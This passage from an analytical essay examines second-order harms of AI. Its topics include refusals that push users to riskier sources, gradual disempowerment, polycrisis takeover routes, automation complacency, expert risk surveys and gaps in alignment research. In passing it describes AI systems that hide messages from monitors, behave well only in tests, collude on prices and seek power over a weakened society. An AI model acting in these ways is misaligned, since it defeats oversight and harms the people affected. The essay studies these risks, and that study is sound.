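Applying the same test to AI safeguards would require information that developers can't get from their own logs. For example, if a company stops its assistant from answering questions about drug doses because the answers are sometimes wrong, some users might guess the dose or ask someone less reliable.

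| Poisonings per 100,000 users | Assistant answers | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| After following the assistant's advice | 10 | 1 |
| After guessing or asking elsewhere | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 30 | 27 |

Poisonings from the assistant's advice fall by 90%, but total poisonings fall by only 10%, or about one for every 33,000 users. The company would have to weigh that reduction against the value of correct answers to everyone else. If poisonings from guessing or asking elsewhere had risen to 32, the safeguard would have increased the total.

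To measure this, the company would have to randomise users and count poisonings among everyone in each group, including people who stopped using the assistant. Hernström and colleagues did something similar when they kept women in the AI group even if the software had failed to analyse their mammograms. The dosing trial would need about five million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI company could recruit that many people, although few drug trials could.

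The company should also keep measuring the effects after the trial, because people may find new ways around the refusals. Paz (2025) similarly argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI regulations often push harm to places where fewer people are looking. Paz offers no data, but regulators could check this by measuring harm both within and outside the activity they regulate.

No trial can directly measure how well a safeguard prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. Developers have to measure a substitute, such as how often a model attempts something dangerous in tests. The Swedish researchers did the same when they counted interval cancers before they could count deaths. But a substitute can mislead if it covers only the early stages. For example, chalk would look like an excellent safeguard if we counted only the falls in the first ten feet of a climb.

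## Can these harms add up to a catastrophe?

The second-order harms that researchers have measured so far fall far short of a catastrophe. Pricing software may have cost German drivers about 2 cents extra per litre, and the STOC conference has twice as many papers to review. People can see harms like these and respond to them. To add up to a catastrophe, the harms would have to spread between institutions, grow faster than people respond, and become impossible to undo.

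Definitions of "catastrophe" vary a lot. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three versions: extinction, an irreparable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

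They also argue that every step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption, for example, doesn't show that people would fail to recover. If a route has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous one has happened, the whole route is only 33% likely. But several routes could lead to the same outcome, so ruling out one doesn't settle the overall risk.

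### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. A government that drives its citizens away loses their labour and taxes, and a company that mistreats its staff may face a strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that if AI replaces human work, institutions will lose this second reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice will become weaker too. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, as employers replace workers with cheaper AI and ministries turn to AI for faster advice.

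The loss of influence could then spread. Companies with few workers could spend their profits on lobbying, a government that taxed those companies would depend less on taxing wages, and AI-generated media could change what voters want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version that ends with people without jobs unable to afford basic needs.

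The second-order harm here would come from what governments do once they no longer need the workers who lost their jobs. This route to catastrophe also depends on people losing the skills they would need to take the work back, and on feedback, if AI changes the preferences by which people judge it.

There is little evidence so far for even the first step. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment. Some groups have lost work, however. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and employment has fallen among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. People would still have plenty of bargaining power at this stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that they will first compete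 with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents.

The argument depends on whether governments that no longer need people would stop serving them, and the existing evidence is mixed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments work hard to protect their pensions because pensioners vote. But pensioners also have working children who would object if the government abandoned them. Political scientists have long argued that governments with oil revenue can ignore their citizens, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose one source of leverage, but no country has tested whether they can survive when citizens lose nearly all of them.

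For the outcome to be permanent, people would also have to lose every realistic way of reversing it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI isn't enough, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could formally keep these safeguards but become unable to use them. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save money, it gets worse at using that judgement. Eventually, people still have the vote but lack the expertise to challenge a decision.

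Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, a society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition, although history suggests there would be conflict. This is a strong objection, because people would probably notice mass unemployment while they still had votes and some ability to strike. But opposition may not make the transition safe. Jedlička thinks the anticipation of very powerful AI could alone cause upheaval, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

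### Crises that make one another worse

Bales considers a world in which no single harm is catastrophic but several occur together, a situation known as a polycrisis. These harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth. The first three mostly involve misuse, so second-order harms are only part of this route to catastrophe. They would contribute mainly by leaving society less able to deal with the other harms.

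Suppose a crisis does $10 billion of damage if the government can respond and $100 billion if it can't, and the government has enough staff to handle two crises at a time. Three crises do $30 billion of damage if they happen in separate years, but $120 billion if they happen at once, because the government can't respond to the third.

Bales gives four reasons why AI might reduce a society's ability to respond. Inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Emergencies use up money and staff. At the peak of Covid, for example, the UK's health system had little spare capacity. Rich people who can buy protection have less reason to fix the problem. And if false information spreads widely, people may not agree on what the problem is.

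The crises could also worsen one another. For example, disinformation might disrupt the economy, unemployment might leave people alienated, and alienated people might believe more disinformation. If each cycle adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm. If it adds 90% as much, the total is ten times the original, and at 100% the total grows without limit. Nobody has measured this percentage for AI, so we don't know whether the added harm would fade quickly or keep growing.

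Countries have recovered from pandemics and world wars, so even a very severe polycrisis need not be permanent. Bales suggests three ways it could be. A small group might take power and keep it with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Competition might push institutions to hand most decisions to AI, as in gradual disempowerment. Or a weakened society might be easier for power-seeking AI systems to take over.

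The first of these requires the state to be too weak to stop a takeover and then strong enough to prevent another. Bales accepts that both could be true at different times, since a state's weakness may lead to a coup that produces a strong state. But this adds a step that needs its own evidence. Bales aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out effects that would reduce it, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation. Any estimate of the likelihood of a polycrisis would have to include those effects.

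### Errors that nobody catches

Institutions survive their frequent mistakes because somebody eventually notices them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most serious AI failures may be the ones that make mistakes harder to notice. This happens when staff learn to trust a system that is usually right, reviewers lack the time or authority to question it, and its polished reports leave out how uncertain the original evidence was. An organisation can keep a human formally in charge long after that person has lost the ability to check the system's work.

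This could go unnoticed. Suppose a tax office adds 100 lasting mistakes a year to its rules and software, and staff find and fix half of the existing mistakes each year. The total settles at 200. The office then adopts an AI system that cuts new mistakes to 50 a year, but staff check less and find and fix only 10% of existing ones.

| | Mistakes found that year | Mistakes left at the end of the year |
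|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 |
| Year 1 with AI | 20 | 230 |
| Year 5 | 30 | 323 |
| Year 10 | 38 | 395 |

The AI system does its job, and a manager who counts only the mistakes staff find will see an 80% improvement in the first year, while the number of hidden mistakes rises towards 500. If some of those mistakes matter only in an emergency, the office may discover many at once.

This route requires both loss of skill and automation complacency. Correlated failure would make it much worse, because an office that relies on the same model as its auditor may not get a useful second opinion. Feedback could also contribute if developers train new models on the output of old ones. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that rare cases may then disappear from the data, though how bad this gets depends on whether developers can still get new material made by people.

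There is some evidence for the separate parts, such as studies in which programmers learned less about finding bugs when AI helped them and different language models made the same mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but no new data, and nobody has shown that AI has made a whole institution worse at correcting itself. To become irreversible, the damage would also have to reach everyone who could repair it. A hospital that has lost its diagnostic skills can hire doctors from another. A profession that has stopped training people to work unaided would find it harder to recover, though it could still rebuild from textbooks and old records if it realised it had a problem.

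### The case that institutions will adapt

The best-known argument against expecting catastrophe comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, not as a separate, superintelligent species. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant.

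Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Invention can be very fast without much diffusion. A model that passes a law exam still can't do a lawyer's job until somebody builds a reliable product, firms reorganise their work around it and regulators allow it. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. This would give institutions time to find and fix problems while the damage was still limited.

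History offers some support. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed a treaty to limit them. Leaded petrol is a less encouraging case, because societies brought its harms under control very slowly. It stopped engines knocking, as its makers wanted, but it also poisoned people for decades. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, the United States started phasing it out in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

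One reply is that AI is now moving too fast for this kind of adaptation. Lead in petrol did the same thing in 1970 as in 1930, so regulators were at least dealing with a fixed problem. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, half an hour would have become a little over an hour and a half within a year. By December 2026, models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. ("Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", so this comparison exaggerates the acceleration somewhat.)

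The table shows why speed matters. It gives a harm's size when an institution responds, relative to its size when the institution first noticed it.

| Time to respond | Harm doubles every 5 years | Every 2 years | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.3 times | 2 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 5.7 times | 380 times |

Adoption has been quick in some respects too. Bengio and colleagues report that by the middle of 2025, 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI, up from 30% the previous December. AI might also speed up its own adoption by building products and integrating them into companies' systems. The forum post *ai is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't affect whether the essay's argument is right.

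Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that the seven-month figure measures what AI can do, and harm needn't grow at the same rate. Many of those American workers may use a chatbot for minor tasks like tidying up emails, which is very different from handing a ministry over to AI. Narayanan has also argued, in slides for a World Bank conference, that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. The Danish and American employment studies fit this view, although they predate the advances of 2026. Some institutions also respond quickly, as the STOC committee did when it wrote new rules before its next conference.

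Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion is strongest against the most extreme scenario, gradual disempowerment, and weaker against overload, which is harmful but much easier to recover from. Gradual disempowerment would require governments and companies to hand over their own work, so their caution would slow it. Overload requires no such decision, since authors could have flooded STOC with papers even if every reviewer had refused to use AI. The laws and procedures that slow an agency's use of AI may also slow its response to a flood of AI-written comments.

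### How experts rate the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

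They did this for two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks with the highest figures among those that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
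| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without extra efforts to reduce the risks, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With those efforts, the number fell to five, including inequality and unemployment at 11%, but every risk still had at least a 5% chance.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the threshold for a catastrophe was low: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. The flash crash of 2010 briefly erased ten times that much money, and most prices recovered within the hour. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities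 to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

None of the 24 categories matches second-order harm. The closest is probably overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 20th for severity but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have considered factors that the severity scale didn't cover. They acknowledge that sudden harms are easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change.

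The survey also can't be used to estimate how likely a polycrisis is, because experts rated each risk separately and weren't asked about the combined probability. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the ratings as if the risks were independent, since they are probably correlated. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%.

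Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. That definition could include most of the harms that concern Kulveit and Bales, but their own report covers only the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The effects on autonomy include loss of skill, automation bias and emotional dependence on chatbots. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so leaving a harm out doesn't mean they consider it unimportant.

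They do mention the larger danger that damage to individual autonomy could build up across economic and political systems until it crosses a threshold, but they call this "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to detect or measure it. Their chapter on loss of control deals with AI systems that actively undermine oversight. A footnote distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they no longer control the outcome.

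## What alignment research covers and what it leaves out

Alignment research mostly concerns AI systems that might not do what people want, while second-order harms come from systems that do. Some of the research is still relevant to these harms, but it usually deals with what happens inside the AI system and leaves out how people respond to it.

### Five families of research

The Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety research, is a good map of the field. Its authors explain in *Methodology* that for the 2025 edition they sorted a year's papers and blog posts into about 70 agendas, each with similar methods or aims. Most of the agendas belong to one of five families:

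- Training and specifications: writing down how a model should behave and training it to behave that way, for instance with human ratings or a written constitution.
- Oversight and monitoring: checking a model's work and reasoning, often with another AI system, and limiting the damage it could do if it turned out to be untrustworthy.
- Interpretability: reading a model's internal activity to find out how it reaches an answer, or whether it is lying.
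- Evaluations: testing what a model can do, such as help to build a weapon, and what it tends to do, such as deceive its developers.
- Multi-agent work: studying how AI systems behave together, whose values they should follow, and how to align larger things, such as an institution that uses AI.

The survey lists about 200 papers and posts on interpretability, 180 on evaluations and 60 on multi-agent work, counting some more than once. The main agendas outside the five families aim at mathematical theories or guarantees of how an AI system will behave, so they too concern the system itself.

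A subject's absence from the survey doesn't prove that researchers neglect it. The survey deliberately leaves out work on policy, misuse, and "resilience and indirect risk", and warns that it will have missed relevant papers.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to 13 problems they might help to solve. The problems with the most agendas are goals that fail to carry over to new situations (29), superintelligent AI that fools its human supervisors (26) and the difficulty of specifying human values (24). None of the 13 is about people changing their behaviour around a system that works. The nearest is the danger that somebody else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first, which has three agendas. But the problems come from one researcher's 2023 list, so an agenda could help with second-order harm without the survey recording it.

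### Which mechanisms the families address

In the table, a family addresses a mechanism if at least one of its agendas aims to study or prevent that mechanism. It partly addresses the mechanism if its methods could help with some of the problem. These judgements are based on the agendas' aims, and individual papers may go further.

| Mechanism | Training and specifications | Oversight and monitoring | Interpretability | Evaluations | Multi-agent work |
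|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Not addressed: makes a model safer without asking what people then risk | Not addressed: watches the model, not its users' caution | Not addressed: looks only inside the model | Partly: test results can correct false confidence | Not addressed: no agenda aims to measure people's risk-taking |
| Loss of skill | Partly: a model could learn to give hints instead of answers | Partly: can help people check work they couldn't do | Not addressed: measures the model, not the user | Not addressed: doesn't test users afterwards | Partly: one agenda fits AI to human roles, which could include teaching |
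| Volume effect | Not addressed: each request is acceptable on its own | Partly: can spot one user with thousands of requests, but not thousands of users with one each | Not addressed: there is no bad reasoning to find | Not addressed: tests the model, not the office that receives its output | Partly: one agenda treats institutions as something to align |
| Feedback | Partly: some work studies how stories about AI become training data | Partly: some work tracks drift when AI systems improve one another | Partly: can trace a behaviour to the data behind it | Not addressed: tests usually end before the output changes any new data | Partly: one agenda covers economies and cultures that include AI |
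| Interaction effect | Not addressed: mostly trains one model at a time | Partly: monitors can read agents' messages | Not addressed: mostly studies one model at a time | Partly: tests whether models can hide messages, though agents can keep prices high without any | Addressed: this is its main subject |
| Harm from safeguards | Partly: weighs safety against needless refusals | Partly: studies how monitoring can teach a model to hide its reasoning | Partly: can show what safety training changed | Partly: can find models that behave well only in tests | Not addressed: no agenda aims at safeguards that backfire |

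Only one of the 30 combinations counts as addressed, while 16 are partly addressed and 13 are not addressed.

The row for risk compensation is the emptiest, probably because researchers can't measure it by studying a model. They would have to count the accidents or bugs that people let through with and without a safer model. The row on safeguards overstates the coverage, because researchers in four families study how a model reacts to a safeguard, but none of that work would find the users who guess a drug dose after an assistant refuses to give one.

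### Ten papers in 18,000

Chalkidis and Søgaard's *Brainrot* tries to measure neglect by searching the proceedings of leading AI conferences for papers on different risks. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health. The search found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction, one from 2023 and one from 2025.

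This was a keyword search of titles and abstracts, because there were too many papers to check by hand. The published keywords for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". A paper on the subject could easily use none of them, since researchers also write about skill formation, unaided performance and over-reliance. (The last of these is on the list of keywords for addiction.)

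The count of zero is also a little suspicious, because engineers often write about offloading a model's data from one kind of memory to another, and it would be odd if none of the 18,000 abstracts mentioned it. According to the appendix to *Brainrot*, the search of conference papers used more specific terms to avoid false matches, so it probably didn't count every use of "offload". That was sensible, but it means nobody can reproduce the zero from the published list alone.

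Researchers may also have published work on deskilling elsewhere, as much of the research on colonoscopy and loss of skill appeared in medical journals. The count is therefore rough evidence that AI researchers rarely discuss deskilling at their own conferences. It does not cover volume effects, feedback or interaction effects. It also ends before 2026, when Anthropic published its experiment on programmers learning a new library.

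Even so, a real gap would be easy to explain. A toxic reply is visible in a single message, but seeing a skill fade requires following a user over many conversations. *Brainrot* adds that companies have little to gain from an assistant that makes people do more of the work.

It also suggests that developers could train models by rewarding them for getting users to think, as well as for being helpful. The researchers instructed the open model DeepSeek V3.2 to balance answering requests against protecting the user's mental abilities. When a user requested a recipe, the model asked questions instead of immediately giving a long answer. They tried this on only three simple requests and did not test whether anybody learned more. The school experiment with a tutoring version of GPT-4 is better evidence that such a design can at least partly protect learning.

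### Does alignment carry over from one system to many?

More papers might not close the gap if Großmann is right that alignment "does not compose" and that aligning individual systems therefore can't be enough. Even if every AI system meets an agreed specification, each deployed system has to deal with the others and with an environment that they are all changing. If developers need a separate test to find out whether the group is aligned, their guarantee for the individual systems did not carry over to the group. A group that passes its own test will still have to deal with customers, institutions and other groups, so the same problem returns.

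Suppose five AI agents choose in turn between two plans. Each would pick the better plan 80% of the time on its own, but the last three copy the first two whenever those two agree. The first two both pick the worse plan 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and the other three then copy them. If all five chose independently, they would all pick the worse plan only 0.03% of the time. A developer who tested each agent alone would measure 80% accuracy in both cases.

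Großmann cites a study in which a tendency to conform pushed groups of agents towards the opposite of their default positions. In another, agents that could talk privately began to pursue conflicting goals, although they had all received the same cooperative goal. He admits that the studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned initially. The experiments on pricing support his argument better, because an agent can do exactly what its owner asked while customers pay more.

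Aligning each AI system doesn't guarantee that a group of them will be harmless, but this argument doesn't show how often aligned systems form harmful groups. Better-aligned agents may usually form better teams, and on some tasks the ethical gap between teams and single agents was smaller with a newer Claude model. Similarly, a bridge can collapse even if every bolt is sound, so engineers test both the bolts and the bridge.

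### Was alignment ever meant to cover this?

A defender of alignment research could reply that it was never meant to prevent every bad effect of AI. Großmann considers a version of this reply in which alignment is meant to prevent only catastrophes, and answers that nobody can reliably tell in advance which harms will become catastrophic. That is true, but the same argument would make every field responsible for almost everything.

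A fairer test is whether somebody else is better placed to deal with the harm. Somebody else usually is when the harm comes from volume. The STOC committee, for example, could limit authors to five papers each, which model training could not have done. Responsibility for loss of skill is shared, since a developer decides whether an assistant offers hints and a school or hospital decides how often people work without it. The model's developers often have to address feedback effects, because the remedy may be to change which records the model learns from. Alignment researchers already count interaction effects between AI agents as part of their field, as the multi-agent agendas show.

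The reply is weakest for risk compensation and harmful safeguards, because in both cases people are responding to the safety work itself. If a developer releases a model more widely because it is safer, researchers who ignore the wider release will overestimate how much good their work did. Similarly, a brake engineer can leave road tolls to the government but still needs to know whether drivers with better brakes go faster.

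This reply also understates what some people expect of alignment. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This implies that development could safely resume afterwards. But if disaster came through gradual disempowerment, solving alignment for each system might not prevent it.

### Could a well-aligned assistant warn people?

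A capable assistant helping Chicago's police plan the introduction of ShotSpotter could have pointed out that an officer checking an alert can't respond to a 911 call. Giving such a warning takes almost no effort, and many second-order harms are just as easy to foresee.

Some harms can't be foreseen. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. Years later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. The system could not have warned of this danger because the pathogen didn't exist yet.

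A warning must also reach someone who has a reason to act on it. This is most likely with loss of skill, because the user who gets the warning is often the one losing the skill. A police force that wants accurate forecasts would want to know if its patrols were distorting its data, and a developer would want to know if a safeguard was sending users to worse sources of advice. Warnings can also reduce risk compensation when people overestimate how safe they are, but they do little when people understand the risk and accept it. With volume effects and high prices, a warning may have no effect or may add to the harm. A job applicant who learns that everyone else is sending more applications has a reason to send more too, and a shop owner who learns that two pricing agents are keeping prices high may want that to continue.

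Frequent warnings have another problem. Suppose one request in 1,000 contributes to a serious second-order harm, and an assistant warns about 90% of those requests but also about 5% of harmless ones.

| Per million requests | Number | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to serious harm | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 |

Fewer than 2% of the warnings would be right, and users would soon learn to ignore them, as Tesla drivers learned to ignore the first silent reminder. An assistant would do better to save its warnings for a few important decisions, such as how to introduce a new system across a city.

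### Penalising side effects

Impact measures try to prevent harm without anyone having to list every harm in advance. In their simplest form, the AI system maximises

score = task reward − λ × side effects

where λ sets how much side effects count. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box. The shortest route would break a vase, and going around it costs 1 point in lost time. Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase. If breaking it costs 3 points, the robot scores 7 by the short route and 9 by the long one, so it goes around.

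Side effects are difficult to measure. Großmann cites a 2020 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues to count what a system makes impossible later, so that the system preserves the ability to carry out future tasks. He accepts that this can work in controlled settings, but expects it to be much harder in society.

Counting side effects could work surprisingly well for some volume effects. In the earlier traffic example, a driver who joins 500 others on the shortcut saves 10 minutes but delays each of them by a fiftieth of a minute, or 10 minutes in total. A navigation app that counted those delays as side effects would stop sending drivers to the shortcut at that point, which would minimize average travel time. But the app would need accurate data on everyone else's journeys, and it could still lose users to a rival.

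A penalty for harmful side effects helps with pricing agents only if it compares their prices with the competitive price, which somebody has to work out. Suppose a shop charges $40 for headphones when the competitive price is $30. If the comparison is with doing nothing, the shop has no harmful side effects, because customers are no worse off than if it sold none.

The baseline for comparison also matters for feedback. In the example of two police districts, no more than about 24 of 1,000 patrols move in any month, so a penalty on changes since the previous month would hardly affect the model. By month 25, however, district B has gained 408 patrols, so a penalty on changes since the beginning would be large.

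Loss of skill could count as a side effect if the future tasks included those the user must do alone, but someone would have to keep testing the user. In the earlier worked example of risk compensation, a car safety device saved ten lives a year overall but led to two more pedestrian deaths. A system that heavily penalised any harm to a bystander would reject that device, along with any other safeguard that hurts a few people and protects many more.

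### Hazard analysis when every part works

Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no part fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a hazard analysis for them. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, summarises the idea behind it, which is that safety belongs to a whole system and never to a single component. The analysis has four steps, which the Chicago police could have followed before they introduced ShotSpotter:

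1. List the losses to prevent. One is that a person who calls 911 waits too long for help.
2. Draw who directs whom, and what each of them knows. The detector alerts dispatchers, dispatchers send officers, and officers report back.
3. For each instruction, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or give it at the wrong time. Sending an officer to an alert is dangerous when nobody else is free to answer an urgent call.
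4. Work out how that could happen and how to prevent it. If dispatchers can't see how many officers are free, the software could show them and hold back weaker alerts when there are too few.

None of this requires the detector to make a mistake. A hospital could use the same steps to find out what happens when its doctors have to work without AI.

The method is harder to use when nobody runs the whole system. A police department can tell its dispatchers to hold an alert, but no one can tell all job applicants to send fewer letters. A general-purpose model also has no single setting to draw, because its users may include a pharmacist, a pupil and a landlord. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report fairly little use so far of system safety engineering for the most advanced AI, and argue that developers need to look beyond their systems'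 intended uses.

Singhal notes that an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, already calls for designers to anticipate misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. One example is a driver who looks away because the car steers itself.

### Adapting society

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take as given what AI can do and who has it, and ask how society could reduce the resulting harm. They describe three kinds of measures. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops the use from doing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. An agency facing a flood of AI-written comments could limit how many each person sends (avoidance), use software to group comments that raise the same issue (defence) and reopen a rule if staff missed an important point (remedy).

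This suits second-order harm better than most alignment research does, because it doesn't require any AI system to misbehave. One of their examples is a society that relies more and more on AI to make decisions, which they say could happen "without any individual intending harm". They suggest human oversight, audits, the power to remove AI systems that decide badly, and limits on automation in high-stakes jobs until the systems have proved trustworthy. Oversight helps only if the overseers can still judge the work, so these measures would also have to preserve people's skills.

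Bernardi and colleagues want society to keep repeating three steps: assess the risks, find possible responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. STOC has reached the last step with its new rules, but won't know how well they work until after the conference. Larger institutions may be much slower. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and harm from AI is often harder to trace to its cause.

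They also argue that a better-adapted society could allow wider use of AI, including the release of models that anyone can download. That may well be worthwhile, but it is a form of risk compensation, because society would give up some of its extra safety in return for more use.

Their approach has gained support. In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They made societal resilience a main area of research, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after deployment. They described resilience mainly as preparing society for failures and misuse, and second-order harm can occur without either. But they also called for research on effects spread across education and work, on AI agents that act together, and on markets and reputation systems suited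 to such agents. They noted that research on AI's wider effects gets far too little attention.

Some of this research could be inexpensive. The meeting's report describes a study of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before journalists at major outlets covered the subject.

### Company safety frameworks and the EU code

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Some of the frameworks have changed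 since then, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on looking for entirely new kinds of risk. OpenAI and Meta explain how they choose which risks to include, and one of their criteria is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Most second-order harms build up slowly, and people can often reverse them, at least at first. A company using that criterion could therefore leave out a gradual loss of skill until it was too late to reverse.

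A framework can also build in risk compensation. Stelling and colleagues recommend that a company state the most risk it will accept and link each dangerous ability to the safeguards it requires. This is much better than leaving the limit unstated. But a company that released a more capable model every time its safeguards improved could stay close to the limit, much like the drivers in Wilde's theory. To make people safer over time, it would have to lower the limit too.

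Singhal argues more broadly that the frameworks provide security instead of safety. They keep a model within boundaries set by its developer, whereas safety would require that the whole system, including its users, pose no more risk than society accepts. This fairly describes the frameworks' scope, though Singhal agrees that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real harm.

In the European Union, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. The underlying law, the AI Act, addresses consequences across society, so it could in principle cover some second-order harms. But as Singhal notes, it defines systemic risks as those specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities".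 Volume effects may not qualify, because even a cheap, unremarkable model can write cover letters and public comments.

Another part of the Act comes closer to addressing loss of skill. It requires organisations that use AI in high-risk settings to assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. A hospital whose doctors could no longer judge a scan without AI might struggle to comply. But the rule applies to each organisation, and does not require anyone to check whether a whole profession is losing the skill.

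Developers have information that could help with harms no single organisation can see. An agency that receives 10,000 comments may not know how many were written by AI, but the company behind the model may be able to see a sudden rise in requests to write them. Großmann proposes that developers and institutions work together directly when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public service. The company could warn the agency early, and the agency could report which comments were useful, without either having to decide whether the model was misaligned.
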